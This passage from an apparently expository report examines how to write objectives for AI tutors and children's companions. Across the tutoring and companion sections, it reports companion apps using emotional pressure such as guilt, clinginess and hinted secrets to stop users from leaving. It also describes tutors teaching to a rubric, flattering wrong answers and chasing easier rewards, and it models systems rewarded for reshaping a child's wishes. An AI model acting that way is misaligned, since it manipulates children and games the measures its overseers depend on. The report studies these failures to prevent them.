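Both studies found a large rise when the prompt stated the rubric. Only Claude Opus 4.8's instructions changed between the two conditions, so it could already push for rigour but mostly didn't without the rubric. When asked to use everything it knew about great tutoring, it tended to be helpful in the ordinary way and over-scaffolded at more than half of the moments in Zhang and colleagues' test. This helps anyone building a tutor, since a paragraph of instructions costs much less than training, but the many children who simply ask a general assistant to tutor them won't have the benefit of those instructions.

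However, some of the rise may be teaching to the rubric, since a model that knows the marking scheme can produce whatever earns marks. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by comparing the mix of moves a tutor made at scaffolding moments with the mix it made at rigour moments, which should differ if the tutor adapts well. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical. For Claude Opus 4.8 it was about 0.18 under both prompts, even though its rigour score had quadrupled. This is possible because a tutor that both helps and challenges at every moment can earn credit at both kinds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference more than doubled, from about 0.14 to over 0.3, which shows that the rise can also be real adaptation.

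With the rubric in the prompt, most of the models asked students to justify their reasoning between 2.8 and 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. When a moment called for rigour, the models adjusted almost entirely by asking for justification more often than they did at scaffolding moments. Teachers can also challenge a child by setting a harder problem, asking her to check her own work, or leaving her to work alone. "How do you know?" is a good question to ask a girl who has just found 5/6, but asking it four times in ten minutes creates the pacing problem that the Eedi tutors kept correcting.

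Eduardo provides a partial check on the rubric. Its training did not include the rubric, yet under a plain prompt its mix of teaching moves was closer to that of the rubric-prompted models than was the mix of any other model without the rubric. So two different methods, describing good teaching and rewarding a simulated student's gain, led to similar behaviour. Part of the resemblance comes from Eduardo's gates, which already forbade giving away solutions, and this makes the agreement weaker evidence for the rubric. When all the models had the rubric in their prompts, the frontier models overtook Eduardo on rigour.

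To tell whether a tutor teaches well or only scores well, researchers would have to grade it on something the prompt doesn't mention, ideally what children can do alone afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether high-scoring tutors help real students learn more.

### Whether students use good feedback

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined what students do with feedback that scores well on a rubric. The researchers studied 10,235 code submissions from undergraduates in an introductory programming course at Berkeley, along with the feedback an AI tutor gave after each failed attempt. A language model graded the feedback on eight points, such as whether it located the mistake and whether it avoided revealing the answer. The model then compared each submission with the student's next one to judge whether the student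 had acted on each sentence of feedback and, if so, whether they had applied it correctly.

Students acted more on feedback that met the rubric's criteria, but when they acted on feedback, meeting the criteria mostly didn't make them more likely to apply it correctly. The exception was that they applied advice correctly more often when the message revealed the answer, which the rubric counts as a fault. In the first of the two semesters studied, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they used from messages that revealed the answer, compared with 50.9% from messages that didn't. In the second, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying. A company that rewarded correct application would therefore push its tutor towards giving answers, as TutorRL's solve rate did.

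The course used a different version of the tutor each semester. Both scored similarly on the rubric, meeting the desired standard at least 87% of the time on every point. But students acted on 64% to 74% of the first version's sentences, depending on the assignment, and 81% to 86% of the second's. The second version looked for likely misconceptions, then aimed its feedback at them. The two groups of students may also have differed, since they took the course a year apart.

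The students were adults who could resubmit as often as they liked, and the study didn't test what they learned. It also relied on a language model to guess why a student had changed her code. Still, it found a problem that graders of transcripts would miss. A child may do nothing with a message that locates her mistake, points to the next step and sounds warm.

### Official and company rules

Governments and companies write rules for products that children use, and some of these rules concern teaching and dependence as well as safety and privacy.

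The UK's Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026, adding material on pupils' cognitive and emotional development and on manipulation. Under the standards, products for pupils should give help in stages, ask for the pupil's own attempt before giving a full answer, and avoid flattery and other techniques that prolong use. An inspector could check for staged help by sending a tutor several hundred scripted homework questions and counting how often the first reply contains the whole solution, although a tutor that gives the solution in three quick stages would still pass. To check for flattery, the inspector could submit the same wrong answer twice, once as a pupil who sounds proud of it and once as a pupil who sounds unsure, and see whether the tutor's verdict changes.

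OpenAI added four principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. The model should put their safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people around them, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what it can and can't do. Scripted conversations can show whether the model refers a distressed teenager to a trusted adult. Treating teenagers in a way that suits their age is a matter of tone, and the low agreement among Google's raters suggests that graders would struggle to judge it. The principles also don't specify how much help with homework is too much.

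Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude addresses dependence more directly. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the reasons they would return to a friend who cares about them, and it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. An adult who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help learning. Anthropic wrote this for a general assistant, and its own app is for adults, although other companies can build products for children on its models. The test of reflection works less well for a nine-year-old. She would happily endorse being given the answer now, and nobody can ask the adult she will become. A parent or teacher would have to answer for her, so the tutor would need to know what they want. A company could check compliance by asking the parent or teacher later which kinds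 of help they regret, and by testing what the child can do without the tutor.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, issued the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. The guidance addresses governments and businesses, and its requirements include safety, privacy, fairness and support for children's development and wellbeing. An auditor can check whether a company consulted children and assessed its product's effects on them. But a company could do both well and still sell a tutor that does children's homework for them, because requirements this general don't specify what the tutor should write to a child who is stuck.

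### Four rules read literally

Niousha and colleagues warn that AI tutors may follow teaching instructions literally where a human tutor would adapt them. One way to find weak wording before children use the tutor is to imagine a tutor that obeys a rule exactly and still fails the child. The writer can then reword the rule so that this imagined tutor would break it.

The familiar loophole in the rule "never give the answer" is to do all the work except the last step, but a tutor can also fail by following the rule in good faith. Suppose a nine-year-old has never understood what a denominator is. The tutor asks what she notices about the two fractions, then what the bottom numbers mean, then what she might try, and she types "idk" each time. It may even refuse to confirm that 5/6 is right when she finally gets there. After fifteen minutes, she comes away believing she can't do fractions, even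 though the tutor has followed the rule throughout.

A better rule protects the step that the child is meant to learn, and limits how long the tutor may withhold it:

- Before she has tried, don't give the answer or carry out the step she is learning.
- After two real attempts, work through a similar problem in full, and then give her a new one to do without help.
- Always tell her whether a finished answer is right.

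A child could type two random numbers to reach the worked example, as some Khanmigo users surely would. This wouldn't help her much, because the example solves a different problem and she still has to solve the new one herself. A company can check whether the rule works by measuring how often children solve the new problem.

The rule "Be encouraging" can lead a tutor to praise a wrong answer without correcting it. If a girl adds the tops and bottoms of two fractions and types 2/5, the tutor may reply that this is fantastic thinking and that she is so close, leaving her to believe that her method is right. Developers can also overcorrect. When Jurenka and colleagues tried to reduce flattery in LearnLM-Tutor, raters found it somewhat better at pointing out mistakes and somewhat worse at pointing out successes, though neither difference was statistically significant.

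The fix is to require that praise be true and specific and never obscure whether the answer is right. The tutor could tell the student that 2/5 isn't the sum, but that she was right to notice that 2/5 is less than a half. If she has called herself stupid, the tutor should respond to that first, without pretending that her answer was nearly correct. A grader with her work can check whether she did what the tutor praised. Another grader can read only the tutor's message and try to tell whether her answer was right. If he can't, she probably couldn't either.

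"Adapt to the child" is the hardest of the four to enforce because no reading of it is obviously wrong. If a girl struggles to add fractions with different denominators, a tutor can adapt by giving her fractions with the same denominator, then giving her more of them when she gets them right. It can adapt to her dislike of writing by never asking for an explanation, and to her love of pizza by talking about pizza. These changes all respond to something real about her, but she still can't add 1/2 and 1/3 by the summer because none of them taught her how.

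The instruction should therefore let the tutor change the examples, the size of the steps, the pace and the amount of help, but only the child's teacher or parents should be able to change the skill or the standard she has to reach alone. If the tutor makes a problem easier, it must later return to the original difficulty. Asking raters whether a tutor adapted is unlikely to work, given how little Google's raters agreed on whether a tutor had identified a student's goal or prior knowledge. A more promising test is to replay the same moment with two children, one who is stuck and one who is ready for something harder. If the tutor responds to both in the same way, it isn't adapting.

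The last rule, "foster independence", can lead a tutor to answer the girl's request for help by telling her she can work it out herself and ending the session. A more talkative tutor might praise independence in every message and ask her to justify each step, which would score as rigour on a rubric, but never let her finish a problem alone. Eduardo did something similar when training removed all independent work from its lessons.

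Independence is easier to specify as a pattern over several problems than as a quality of one message. The rule should require the tutor to reduce its help from one problem to the next, restore some if the child fails, and give none on the last problem. A tutor could still meet this rule by giving too much help on the first problem so that the amount falls afterwards. To catch that, someone has to give the child a problem a few days later with the tutor switched off. The rule should also let her ask her teacher or her brother when she is stuck, because her parents wouldn't want her to become so independent that she never asks anybody for help.

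## Companions and children whose wishes are still forming

A written rule for a tutor can protect the step a child is meant to learn. A companion usually has nothing comparable to protect, so its makers may simply tell it to give users what they want. That works tolerably for an adult ordering groceries, since the shop's software has little effect on which bread he likes, but much less well for a child who talks to the same companion every day. After a few months, some of the child's wishes will have come from the companion, so a company that goes by those wishes is partly judging the companion by a standard the companion helped to set.

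### Wishes that change

Developers train most chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target. They accept preferences as a target for narrow jobs such as mathematics homework, where people can usually say how much they care about correctness compared with length. But when someone uses an assistant for years, many of their preferences will change during that time.

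Preferences change for several reasons, and some changes deserve more respect than others. A child may learn something new, reconsider, or take up the violin in the hope of coming to love it. People also adapt their preferences to what is available. A girl with nobody to sit with at lunch may come to prefer sitting alone with her tablet, and a companion that satisfied this preference would treat her lack of friends as a choice.

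One solution is to aim for what the child would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this solution partial, because it covers only the changes that come from learning or reflection. It doesn't cover a boy who gives up dragons for football, since he hasn't corrected a mistake. It is also hard to say what a ten-year-old would want if he were fully informed. Even the adult he will become, who is the obvious person to ask, depends partly on how people and machines treat him now.

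### Judging at the start, at each moment and at the end

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematics. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes his preferences, beliefs and moods, and write the reward as *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The same event can then earn different rewards under different values of θ. The transition rule becomes

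*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

which is the probability of the next situation *s*′ and the next state of mind θ′, given the current ones and the system's action *a*. What the system does therefore changes both what happens to the child and the standard by which he judges it.

Someone now has to choose whose judgement counts. Over *H* sessions, numbered from 0, three obvious choices are:

- **The child at the start:** add up *R*_θ₀ for every session.
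- **The child at each moment:** add up *R*_θₜ, using his state of mind in session *t*.
- **The child at the end:** add up *R*_θ_H for every session, including the early ones.

Suppose the boy who likes drawing dragons has a companion that can either help him draw or tell him a dragon story each day. Helping him draw is difficult because he has to do most of the work and some of the pictures go wrong. Stories take almost no effort to produce and reliably please anyone who likes them. At first he rates a drawing session at 6 and a story at 2 (all numbers here are invented). After three stories his tastes change, and from then on he rates a story at 10 and a drawing session at 1.

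| Who judges | 5 drawing sessions | 5 stories | 10 drawing sessions | 10 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy at the start | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| The boy at each moment | 30 | 26 | 60 | 76 |
| The boy at the end | 30 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

Judging by the boy's tastes at the end favours stories however short the series, as long as it is long enough to change him. Now that he loves stories, he looks back and rates the first three 10, although he would rather have been drawing at the time. Changing his taste therefore scores higher than helping him with what he came for. The objective rewards making a child love whatever the company can most easily supply to perfection, whether or not it has any merit. If the company could get him to rate a still picture of a dragon at 11, showing it to him every day would score higher than the stories.

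With moment-by-moment judging, the answer depends on how far ahead the system plans. The first three stories lose 12 points in total compared with drawing, and each later one gains 4, so stories are ahead overall from the seventh session. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. In these cases, if the best average rating available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

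Judging the companion by the boy's initial wishes protects his drawing only because he arrived wanting to draw. If he had arrived wanting only stories, the companion would supply them indefinitely and coax him back whenever he picked up a pencil. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Going by someone's initial wishes can also destroy those wishes. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. The same problem may arise with a seven-year-old who has announced that she will be a champion gymnast.

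Existing systems roughly match some of these objectives. Recommendation software that learns from clicks as they happen is closest to judging at each moment. Carroll and colleagues liken training on people's ratings of finished replies to judging at the end. A companion trained on how much children said they had enjoyed each conversation would therefore be close to judging at the end, the objective that leaves the most room for changing the child.

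### Attempts to limit influence

Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it makes the person's wishes develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

Developers could try to remove the incentive by making the system plan less far ahead. In the example, a companion that considered only today's session would help the boy draw, because 6 is more than 2. But some bad influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait pleases people now and loses their trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. A company also reintroduces a long horizon if it compares versions by how many children still use them after a month, even if it trained the system with a short one.

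Forbidding a tutor from influencing a child's wishes at all would rule out teaching. The tutor could not, for example, make a girl like fractions or even fear them less.

Carroll and colleagues propose a middle course in which the system may follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, both now and in every state of mind they might come to have. Suppose that without the companion the boy would draw by himself, which he rates at 5 with his present tastes and 1 with his later ones. Helping him draw is allowed, since its ratings are 6 and 1. Telling him five stories in a row is not, because at present he would rather be left alone, though the rule would allow one story in five sessions. The rule would also forbid many fractions lessons, because a child who hates fractions today would rate the lesson below doing nothing, even if she will be grateful for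 it at fifteen. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to meet the standards of a role rather than satisfy preferences. They say a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone values, helps with hard choices without claiming to know the best answer, and lets people's values develop without manipulating them. The people affected should agree on the standards for each kind of system. This is promising for tutors, because teaching is an old occupation and most families know roughly what to expect of it. There is no such agreement about companions for children. For example, a friend may sulk when a child goes home, but a babysitter should not. A company that calls its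 product a friend can claim a friend's freedom to be needy, even though the company has nothing at stake in the friendship.

### What companions say at goodbye

The incentive to influence a child's wishes is strongest in companions. The company's income from subscriptions, advertising or purchases depends on the child's wish to keep talking, which the companion can strengthen by what it says. The effect of this incentive is easiest to observe when a user tries to leave.

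*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, and the researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at a secret, claimed to need the user, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics. It is run by a public benefit corporation to support people's wellbeing.

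The contrast suggests that a company's aims matter, but one well-behaved app isn't enough to establish that. The replies also don't show that anyone trained the companions to keep people from leaving. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy by design, and a model trained on many romances can produce a tearful goodbye without being rewarded for it. Still, a company that chooses between versions by how much time people spend on the app would have a reason to keep such replies.

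To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion's reply was chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
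| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Anger helped to explain the extra messages under all five, and curiosity explained them when the companion hinted at something unsaid. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people were polite about it. One promised to come back after eight in the evening. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have counted all of these.

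The participants' average age was 42, and nobody has run the same experiment on children. Children would probably find it no easier to leave, since adults spend years teaching them that it is rude to walk away from someone who is talking. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested chatbot-powered talking toys and found that some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. The group tested only a handful of products, so we can't tell from this how common such toys are.

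### Teaching and manipulation

A teacher who wants a boy to care about perspective might show him how it makes the wing of the dragon he is drawing seem to come out of the page. A companion designed to keep him there might tell him the dragon will be sad if he goes. Both try to change what he wants by appealing to his feelings rather than by argument, but most people would call the first teaching and the second manipulation.

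Carroll and colleagues point out that if you keep every number in an example and change only the story around it, influence that seemed sinister can seem welcome. The difference between the two therefore has to come from something other than the mathematics.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. This fits a feed that learns when a teenager is vulnerable and exploits those moments. It fits less well when a companion begs a child not to leave, because that influence is open. The definition is also too broad for small children. It would count a teacher's catchy counting song as manipulation, because they rarely notice that the teacher made it catchy on purpose.

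De Freitas and colleagues look for messages that arouse a particular emotion, come after the person has clearly decided to leave, and try to override that decision. This test is narrow, but a reviewer can apply it to a transcript. For slower kinds of influence, it helps to ask what the child can do afterwards. Once the boy understands perspective, he can judge drawings better, and he may decide that perspective is dull and go back to flat dragons. He learns nothing from the sad dragon that would help him decide whether to stay.

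A company could also be required to tell parents exactly what the system does to a child's wishes, and why. Few parents would buy a toy dragon if they were told it looks sad to make their son play longer, but some would be delighted by one that looks sad when he skips piano practice. Parents' authority over the goal doesn't make every method of reaching it fair to the child, so their consent can't be the only test.

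### Attachment and lonely children

A 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, cited in The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’*, found that nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The survey can't show whether using AI led to this preference, because children who already found people difficult may have been the ones who turned to AI.

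Young people can become attached to a machine quickly. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that the robot had feelings and could be a friend, though the 15-year-olds were less likely to say so. A hidden person was controlling the robot, so it could talk far better than any toy of the time. Current chatbots can hold such a conversation without an operator, and a child can talk to one every evening.

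An isolated child might still be better off with a companion than with nobody. *Me, Myself and AI* (2025), by the British charity Internet Matters, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used chatbots, 12% said they did so because they had no one else to talk to, rising to 23% among vulnerable children. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier experiments on adults, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. But feeling less lonely for now doesn't necessarily help a child make friends, and it might remove some of the discomfort that would have pushed her to try.

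*Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot* (Scassellati et al., 2018) came closer to testing whether such help carries over to people. Twelve autistic children aged 6 to 12 spent half an hour a day for a month playing social games with a robot and a caregiver. The robot modelled social behaviour, such as looking at whoever was speaking. Afterwards the children were better at sharing attention with an adult when the robot wasn't there. The study was tiny and had no separate control group, and autistic children's difficulties are not the same as shyness. Its design is still useful because a person took part in every session and the researchers measured the result without the robot present. No similar trial seems to have tested a commercial chatbot with shy children.

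### Rules for companions

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists the firms as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they limit harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement, which is close to asking what they optimise for. It doesn't appear to have published any findings. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes a separate, wider investigation of AI companies. The courts have not resolved much either. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide, so no trial will decide whether a chatbot contributed to his death.

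California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Every operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take steps to prevent sexually explicit material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required operators to guard against rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law focuses largely on warnings, with very little about what the system should optimise for.

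China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. In The Straits Times' translation, services must not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction". Xinhua reports that they must remind users after two hours of continuous use and step in when they detect signs of dependence. CGTN (2026) adds that companies may not offer virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent for children under 14.

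The two-hour reminder in the Chinese rules is easy to check, but it doesn't help a child who says goodbye after twenty minutes and hears from his dragon companion that it will miss him. The ban on inducing dependence would cover that reply, but someone has to decide when fondness becomes dependence. The rules exempt study aids that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A tutor that comforts a girl every time she calls herself stupid could be close to losing that exemption.

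Withdrawing a companion can hurt too. Several large Chinese platforms suspended their companion features before the deadline, and The Straits Times quotes users who wrote about it as a bereavement. One had spent more than two years with the same companion. If a child has become attached, withdrawing the companion also influences the child, and a company should plan for that before selling the product.

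### Being needed less

A company could reward a companion when the child needs it less over time. This is appealing because good teachers and therapists work towards being unnecessary, and because it opposes the company's interest in keeping the child dependent on its product. It also encourages the companion to help with the rest of the child's life. If a girl is nervous about joining the choir, helping her rehearse what to say on the first day should mean she has fewer lonely evenings later and needs the companion less.

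A child's need for a companion is hard to measure. Suppose a child used to talk to the companion for an hour a day and now talks to it for twenty minutes. She may have joined a choir, the companion may have become curt with her, or she may have moved to a rival app. The log would look the same in all three cases, and curtness is by far the easiest for training to produce. A companion rewarded for reducing need could also encourage dependence in the first month so that it could reduce that dependence in the second.

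The worst case is a child who has nobody else. Suppose she writes at ten at night that everyone at school hates her, and the companion tells her to talk to a friend. That advice would be sound for most children, but she has just said she has no friends, so the companion is turning her away too. If she were in danger, the reply could do serious harm. Any version of this objective must exclude times when a child is in distress, and count a fall in use as success only if someone who knows the child can confirm that she has other people to turn to.

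Some needs shouldn't shrink. A child who can't speak may rely on a device to talk for the rest of her life, and her parents would be appalled to hear that its makers were rewarding it for being used less. We also don't usually think a friendship has gone well because the friends need each other less. Rewarding an AI for being needed less suits skills that a child can learn and keep, but it suits companionship only when the companionship was meant to lead to something else.

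### Empowerment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant empowers people to choose for themselves. Researchers have a formula for one version of this idea, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). It measures how much a person's choice of action affects what happens next:

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

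*I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*s*′ | *s*)]

Here *A* is the child's action, or a series of actions, *S*′ is the resulting situation, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. *I* is the mutual information between them, which is how much someone who saw the result would learn about what she had done. The maximum is over all the probabilities she might assign to her possible actions. Her empowerment is 0 if everything she could do leads to the same result, and log₂ *N* bits if she can reliably bring about any one of *N* results.

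A shy girl in the playground can speak to another child or stay silent. Speaking starts a conversation half the time, and staying silent never does, so her empowerment is about 0.32 bits. If rehearsing with a companion raised her chance of success to 90%, her empowerment would be about 0.76 bits. The measure rises when her attempts become more dependable as well as when she has more of them, which seems right.

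Its main advantage is that the formula doesn't include her wishes. Making her love dragon stories would not raise the score by itself, which removes the main incentive behind the boy's ten stories. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what she will want at twenty. A child who can read, swim and start a conversation is better prepared for almost any life she might choose, which is also why the idea of an open future appeals to people.

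But the formula counts results regardless of their value. If the companion's app lets her give her avatar any of 16 hats, she gains 4 bits, more than five times what she would gain from being able to start conversations dependably. A seven-year-old who learns to open the medicine cupboard also becomes more empowered. The designer can list the results that count and leave out the hats and the medicine, but then the list determines most of the objective, and choosing what goes on it reopens the argument about which options matter for an open future.

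The companion can also raise the score by making itself indispensable. If it will write her essay or order a pizza when she asks, she can bring about many things, but only while she has it with her. Measuring what she can do with the system switched off removes this loophole, but it would also give the companion no credit for being useful while it is on.

Keeping a child's options open can also mean avoiding worthwhile commitments. A girl who promises to feed a neighbour's rabbit all summer, or joins a team that practises every Saturday, gives up other things she could have done with the time. A companion rewarded for her empowerment might advise against both, and even against close friendships, because friends would expect her to spend time with them.

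## Combining several measures into an objective that resists misreading

Any objective a company can write down will omit something that matters to a child, as the empowerment formula omits friendship and minutes of use omit learning. Adding more measures helps, but the company then has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### What an omission costs

Suppose a girl has ten free hours a week. She spends *m* of them on a skill that her tutor's makers measure and *u* on play, which they don't. Let the value of her week be √*m* + √*u*, so that each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. Before she gets the tutor, she spends four hours on the skill and six on play.

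| Hours on the skill | Hours of play | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A tutor rewarded only for *m* improves the child's week slightly at first, by moving an hour from play to practising the skill. But its reward keeps rising as it moves more hours, so it continues until she never plays and her week is worth much less than before the tutor came. A company that ended a short trial at five hours would have seen only the improvement.

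Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a system an objective that covers only some of them. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could have given up a little more of it to gain something that counts. This may do little harm, but two further conditions make it disastrous:

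- Trade-offs between the features eventually stop being worthwhile, for example because resources are limited and more of any one thing is worth less and less.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough for the loss to outweigh everything gained.

However bad an outcome the person names, the system will then end up at least that badly, whatever method of optimisation it uses.

The girl's play can't fall below zero hours, so her week can't be worth less than 3.16. If her parents insisted on four hours of play, the tutor would stop at six hours of the skill and her week would be worth 4.45, the same as before. They could protect her this way without measuring the value of play or including it in the reward. The theorem also assumes that the features compete. If playing shop taught her fractions, a tutor rewarded for fractions would have a reason to leave time for it.

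Adding one more measure doesn't solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an imaginary recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. The total value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two of these the designers reward.

### Four ways to combine measures

Suppose a company measures how many children can add fractions alone a month after their lessons, and how many are willing to have more lessons. It has three versions of its tutor (the figures are invented):

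| Tutor | Can add fractions alone | Willing to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 70% |
| Drill | 66% | 30% |
| Entertainer | 40% | 95% |

Most parents would probably choose Steady. Whether the company does depends on how it combines the two numbers.

A **weighted sum** multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, Entertainer wins, scoring 135 to Steady's 130. Steady wins only if learning counts between 1.25 and about 6.7 times as much as willingness, and above that Drill wins. A weighted sum trades learning against willingness at a fixed rate, so enough willingness can make up for any loss of learning.

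A system trained on a combination of measures can raise whichever one is easiest to raise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a language model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same failure in a model that collected its secondary rewards while its answers became less accurate. A tutor rewarded for both pleasing and teaching a child may likewise concentrate on pleasing her, because that is usually easier.

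Weights can also lose their meaning during training. A common method compares several conversations about the same problem and rescales their total rewards. Liu and colleagues show that with two conversations and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one conversation fails both tests, training encourages the other equally whether it passes one test or both. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them, as PEARL does with its eight scores, restores the difference. But *What Broke & Why* warns that separate rescaling gives correctness no more weight than a trivial measure. The two findings are compatible, since designers can rescale each reward separately and then restore the priorities in another way.

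The company can set a **minimum level** for one measure and maximise the other. If at least half the children must be willing to continue, it picks Steady. This method needs no exchange rate between the measures, but somebody has to know how much is enough. It also doesn't reward exceeding the minimum, so a version with 50% of children willing to continue and 61% on the other measure would replace Steady. An average can also hide a problem, because the willing half might be all the children who found fractions easy to begin with.

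A **gate** applies to each child or session rather than to the average. The company might count a child's willingness only if she can add fractions alone. If willingness and this ability are unrelated, Steady scores 42%, Entertainer 38% and Drill 20%. Liu and colleagues found that giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better than increasing the harder one's weight. Once the gate was in place, changes to the weights also had more of their intended effect. *CONCUR* (2026) combines gates and weights. A model receives a reward for brevity only if it has done the main task well, and each reward also has a weight.

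Many of those experiments involved tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A gate on good teaching has to rely on a judge, whose mistakes make it less reliable. Udeshi and colleagues report that their judge misses 29% of the cases in which Khanmigo gives away the final answer, and that another judge misses 41% of Khanmigo's mathematical errors. If these judges were used as gates in training, they would let such conversations through, and the tutor would drift towards giving away answers and making errors in ways the judges miss.

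**Strict priority** ranks the measures and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. If learning comes first, Drill wins by six points, however many children it puts off mathematics. Exact ties are rare, so the lower measure would hardly ever matter. The company could treat differences of less than ten points as ties, which would let Steady win. But it might then give up six points of learning for more willingness at every launch, a loss of 24 points after four launches. Khan Academy ranks its metrics less strictly, and staff may sacrifice some of a primary metric for a secondary one if they can justify it with analysis.

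The company can use a gate for any rule a tutor could break in a single session, such as not giving away the answer, and a minimum for anything a child needs enough of, such as willingness to continue. It can then concentrate on raising one measure, which should be as close as possible to lasting learning.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers who know their objective is incomplete can build a system that takes this into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designers wanted rather than as a definition of it.

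Designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Suppose a company pictured lessons at four in the afternoon and never thought to penalise lessons at ten at night. A reward with such a penalty would have led to exactly the same lessons at four, so the company might equally well have meant that one. The method expresses this as a probability:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

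*V* is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the situations the designers pictured. The number β is higher for designers who are better at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a lesson at ten at night has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. The average is +0.4, so a tutor that maximised the average would keep teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the system plan for the worst reward among a sample of plausible ones. If the sample includes the −5, the tutor will end the lesson.

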